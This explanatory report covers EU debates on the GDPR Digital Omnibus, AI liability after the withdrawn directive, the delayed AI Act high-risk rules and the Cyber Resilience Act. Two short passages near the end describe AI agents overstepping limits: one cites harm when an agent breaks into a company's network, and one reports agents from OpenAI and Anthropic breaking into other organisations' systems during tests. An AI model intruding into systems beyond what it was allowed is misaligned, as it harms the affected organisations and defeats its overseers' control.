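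Pressure to loosen data protection rules predates the current enthusiasm for AI. In his December 2022 briefing on commercial surveillance, Mildebrath reported growing claims that data protection endangered Europe's "data-driven prosperity". He wanted the debate to start from an account of how internet companies tracked people across devices and services.

### The Digital Omnibus regulation

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus regulation on 19 November 2025. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law. Two of the proposal's changes to the GDPR, which Car describes in the Parliament's tracker, matter most for AI developers.

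The first would narrow the definition of personal data. For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with codes, keep the key and send the records to an AI company. Under the proposal, the records would not be personal data for the company if it had no means of identifying the patients, so the GDPR would not restrict its use of them.

The second change would let companies rely on "legitimate interest" to train and operate AI systems. This legal basis does not require consent, but a company must weigh its own interests against those of the people whose data it uses. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that AI developers often rely on it already, although lawyers dispute whether they can. The new clause would settle much of that dispute in the developers' favour.

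Supporters argue that clearer rules would cut costs and give European firms more data to work with. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council, promised that the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Advocates put the savings at €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), but that figure is for the wider package, which also covers cookies and the AI Act, so it is a poor guide to the value of the AI clause. The case for legal certainty is stronger, because a small developer is less able than Google to afford years of litigation over its training data.

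The EU's data protection authorities opposed the new definition of personal data. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". In the hospital example, the patients would lose their GDPR rights against the AI company even though the hospital could still identify them.

The AI clause drew the sharpest attack from Schrems's group, noyb. Its *AI*, published in October 2026, calls the clause a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb reads the clause as letting companies use almost any personal data they can obtain, including decades-old chats and data about people who have never been their customers. It expects large American companies to benefit most, because they hold the most data and capital. That is a good answer to the competitiveness argument, since loosening the rules on everyone's data gives the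 most help to companies that have already collected it.

Its claim that AI companies' interests would "automatically" prevail is less certain. As Cornelißen summarised it, the clause refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, under which a person's rights can outweigh a company's interests. A court could therefore still require companies to weigh those rights against their interests. People would also keep their right to object, but that right is of limited use to people who do not know a company has their data.

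The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It dropped the new definition of personal data and instead proposed rules and guidance on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). It kept the AI clause and would also allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI clause. The two accounts may be compatible, because the German objections Rudl reported concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

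Parliament has not yet taken a position and expects to vote on one in February 2027. Its political groups were still far apart in early October, according to Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). MEPs had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and e-Privacy, by noyb's count in *Ranking*. Negotiations with the Council can start only after Parliament votes, so the current GDPR still applies to AI developers for now.

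## Who briefed MEPs on AI liability, the AI Act and cyber resilience, and what did they say?

Four of Mildebrath's colleagues wrote the EPRS briefings on these subjects. Tambiama Madiega covered the AI Act and the proposed AI Liability Directive, Maria Niestadt covered the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, and Polona Car and Stefano De Luca covered the Cyber Resilience Act. Madiega told MEPs that people harmed by AI would struggle to prove their claims. Consumer groups found the Commission's proposed liability directive too weak, while industry found it too strong. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025, and MEPs are still arguing about whether to bring it back.

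### The AI Act, edition by edition

Madiega is the only named author of the main briefing on the AI Act. The title page of the first edition, *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), also credits a colleague for drawing the graphic. The references list Mildebrath as co-author of the facial recognition paper.

In November 2021 the Act was a seven-month-old proposal, and Madiega devoted much of the briefing to its critics. One group of legal scholars found the definition of AI unclear and feared that harmful software would escape the rules. Another thought the definition was so broad that it would lead to over-regulation. Both groups worried that companies would assess their own high-risk systems and that people harmed by AI had no means of redress.

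Later editions followed the negotiations. In the June 2023 edition, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the European Parliamentary Research Service reported that Parliament wanted special duties for the makers of such models. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, March 2024) described the political deal shortly before the final vote. The fourth edition, *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, September 2024), sets out the finished law, including its presumption that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. It also reports new criticisms, including a call for more rights for people harmed by AI.

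### Why victims struggle to prove their case

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate victims, so someone harmed by an AI system has to sue, usually under national law. Liability is normally fault-based, which means the victim must prove that they suffered damage, that the defendant was at fault, and that the fault caused the damage. Under strict liability, which countries reserve for certain risks, the defendant pays even if nobody did anything wrong.

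Madiega (2023) explained in *Artificial intelligence liability directive* that AI makes fault and causation especially hard to prove. For example, a self-employed baker might lose her shop because a bank refused her a loan after another company's credit-scoring system gave her a low score. She would not know who built the system, what data they trained it on or which facts about her counted. The developer may be unable to explain the score either, because a model can combine thousands of factors in ways that no engineer chose. If the system keeps learning, the version that an expert examines for the court may differ from the one that scored her.

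Businesses also faced the risk that courts in 27 countries would apply old rules to AI in different ways. In an EU survey, 33% of companies named liability as a major external obstacle to adopting AI.

### One claim under the proposed directive

The Commission's proposal of September 2022 kept fault-based liability but helped claimants with the evidence. The baker would first try to get the evidence from the software company. If that failed and her claim was plausible, a court could order the company to disclose documentation and logs for its high-risk system. The order had to be necessary and proportionate, and the court had to take trade secrets into account. If the company disobeyed, the court could presume the breach of duty that the missing evidence was meant to prove.

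If the documents show that the company trained the system almost entirely on data about people with salaried jobs, that would probably breach the AI Act's requirements for training data, and the breach would count as fault. Failing to register the system would not have been enough alone, because it is unlikely to have changed her score.

The baker would also have to show that the low score led to the refusal, perhaps by citing the bank's lending policy. The court would then presume that the poor training data had produced the low score, as long as this was reasonably likely. This presumption of causality covers the step she could hardly ever prove, because it took place inside the model. Madiega writes in one sentence of the briefing that the claimant must prove that the breach "caused the damage", which would leave little to presume, but the fuller explanation later in the briefing is correct.

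The company could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that her missed payments would have produced the same score whatever the training data. It could also avoid the presumption by proving that she had enough evidence and expertise to establish the connection herself. If the system was not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court found the connection "excessively difficult" to prove, a term the upper house of the German parliament considered imprecise.

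Even then, the baker might get nothing, because the directive let each country decide which kinds of damage a court could compensate. Some countries are much more reluctant than others to compensate purely financial losses.

### Too weak for consumers, too strong for industry

Parliament had asked for more in October 2020, when it adopted a resolution by Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP, calling for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission rejected even a full reversal of the burden of proof, which would have made companies prove they were not responsible, because it feared this would hamper innovation. It offered to reconsider strict liability five years after the directive took effect in national law.

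BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told lawmakers that consumers would still be unable in practice to prove fault. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, wanted strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted it for high-risk systems. Industry groups objected to the cost of insurance, the disclosure of confidential information and the breadth of the presumptions. SMEunited, which represents small firms, complained that nobody could tell which systems the rules would cover while the AI Act was still under negotiation.

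Madiega also reported a more basic objection from academics, that a complex system can cause harm even when everyone involved has met their duties, leaving no fault for a court to connect to the damage. This is the strongest argument for strict liability. Industry's fear of a flood of claims is less convincing, because claimants would still have had to show a breach, which would have taken money and technical advice.

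### Hacker's impact assessment

EPRS published a further impact assessment of the proposal in September 2024, at the request of Parliament's legal affairs committee. The official page for *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024) names an external author, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, though commentators often attribute its conclusions to EPRS itself. Hacker criticised the Commission for considering too few options and for an "abridged" analysis of costs and benefits, particularly those of strict liability.

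Hacker wanted the directive to cover more systems. His category of "high-impact" AI included self-driving cars, more kinds of insurance software and general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, according to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*. He also proposed strict liability for harm from systems the AI Act bans. To obtain evidence from a company, a claimant who was not a competitor would need to show only that damage had occurred and that an AI system was involved. The company would then have to disclose its evidence in a form non-experts could understand.

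For high-risk AI in general, Hacker discussed a mixture of strict and fault-based liability. He had explained the reason for mixing them in an earlier paper (Hacker, 2022). Strict liability suits self-driving cars and medical systems because society does not want them to hurt anyone. But a credit-scoring system has to turn some people down, and a company could not operate if it had to compensate everyone it correctly rejected. For such systems he preferred rebuttable presumptions, so the baker would still have had to deal with the question of fault.

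His most ambitious recommendation was to replace the directive with a regulation on liability for all software. Covering all software would avoid disputes about whether a program counts as AI. But MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* points out that makers of ordinary software have no AI Act duties to follow, so it would be less clear what they had to do to avoid liability. Linklaters thought governments would resist this because it would interfere deeply with their own liability laws.

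### Voss, Złotowski and the withdrawal

Governments were already resisting the milder version in November 2024, when France, Italy and Denmark were among the countries that repeated their objections at a Council meeting, according to MediaLaws. Some governments thought the text was too complex for victims, and some wanted the Commission to withdraw it.

Voss was the legal affairs committee's rapporteur on the AI Liability Directive. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who drafted the internal market committee's opinion, wanted to stop it. He argued that it was premature, lacked evidence and could damage innovation and competitiveness, according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*.

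The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. Złotowski's committee continued to examine it, although he strongly opposed keeping it, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve*. In May the committee adopted an opinion that called the directive "premature and unnecessary" and urged the legal affairs committee to propose its rejection. Voss still planned a draft report for June and a plenary vote in February 2026, according to De Luca's *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's tracker entry for the proposal. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner argued in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025) that European AI might be slower to develop, but that customers would want it if they trusted it, and that this trust depended partly on a clear route to compensation.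 The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

Between the announcement and the formal withdrawal, Parliament published another study for the legal affairs committee, which a parliamentary department other than EPRS had commissioned. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2025) recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible for paying, so a victim would not have to work out which of several companies was to blame.

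Bertolini's study supported Voss's view that the EU needed a law on AI liability. But it also found the Commission's original text worse than no legislation at all, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). Bertolini's main concern was fragmentation. The proposal set out when courts should presume causation but left much else to national law, so the same accident could still lead to different results in different countries.

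### Does the EU need a separate liability law?

Opponents of a separate law rely mainly on the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and now covers software, including AI, as De Luca (2023) explained in *New Product Liability Directive*. Governments have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

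| | Revised Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Individuals | Individuals and businesses |
| Against whom | Mainly the manufacturer | Anyone whose fault affected the system, including a company that uses it |
| What the claimant must prove | A defect, damage and the link between them, with some help from presumptions | A breach of duty, damage, and that the AI output caused the damage |
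| What harm counts | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data | Whatever national law compensates |

The product rules cover the most obvious cases, such as a robot that injures its owner. They don't cover the baker, whose loss is purely financial, or a company whose network an AI agent has broken into. MediaLaws lists discrimination and violations of privacy and dignity as further gaps. Bertolini criticised the rules even where they apply. Claimants still bear a heavy burden of proof, according to the law firm DDG, and a manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

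The argument that a separate law is premature has some force for physical injuries, since courts have not yet applied the new product rules. It is weaker for financial loss and discrimination, which those rules do not cover, so court judgments under them will not fill the gap. The withdrawn directive would have filled it only partly, so it would be better to decide at EU level which losses a victim can recover than to revive the old text.

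The debate resumed in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new law that also covered the testing and development of AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish MEP from Voss's political group, replied that the AI Act was enough.

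Speaking for the Commission, Jozef Síkela said that it had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance" in the Council and saw no agreement coming (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He said the AI Act and the product rules provided partial cover. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, objected that its fines can punish a company without compensating the victim. Benifei is right about the Act, but a new proposal would still need the agreement of many of the governments that disliked the last one.

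### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. By 2025, preparations were clearly late. In her March 2026 briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Maria Niestadt explained that some countries had not yet named the authorities responsible and that the technical standards were not ready. Without standards, companies have to interpret broad requirements such as "robustness" for themselves.

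In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the rules start some months after it confirmed that the standards were available, with final deadlines in case they never were. The Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to The Sofia Globe's *European Parliament approves AI Act amendments, 'nudifier' ban* (2026).

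Parliament had backed its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported. The Council gave its final approval later that month. The law also bans AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent.

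Digital rights groups objected to the delay because it leaves people without the Act's protection for longer. Amnesty's Joshua Franco warned that the changes would weaken already weak transparency rules. Many groups were also angry that the Commission wanted to drop a registration duty. Under the Act, a company that decides its system is not high-risk, although it is used in a sensitive area, must record that decision in an EU database. Without this record, outsiders would find it much harder to spot wrong decisions. The Council and Parliament's committees restored a simpler version of the duty in their positions.

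Critics also questioned the Commission's decision not to carry out a separate impact assessment, which it justified by calling the changes "technical in nature". The Commission estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year. According to Niestadt, more than half of that would come from removing companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The delay in technical standards is a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules, but it does not justify removing this duty, which needs no such standards. Parliament's committees wanted companies to keep some responsibility for training their staff.

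The delay would have affected the baker even if the liability directive had survived. Her claim relied on the AI Act's requirements for training data, and the company that scored her does not have to meet them until December 2027.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Car and De Luca's briefing covers the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements, from baby monitors to operating systems. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 because many manufacturers sold insecure products and then stopped updating them. Under the Act, a manufacturer must design products to be secure. Before selling a product, it must assess the risks, choose secure default settings and fix any known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. It must then fix new vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years.

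Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems. If a high-risk AI system is covered by both laws and meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, it also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove the same thing twice.
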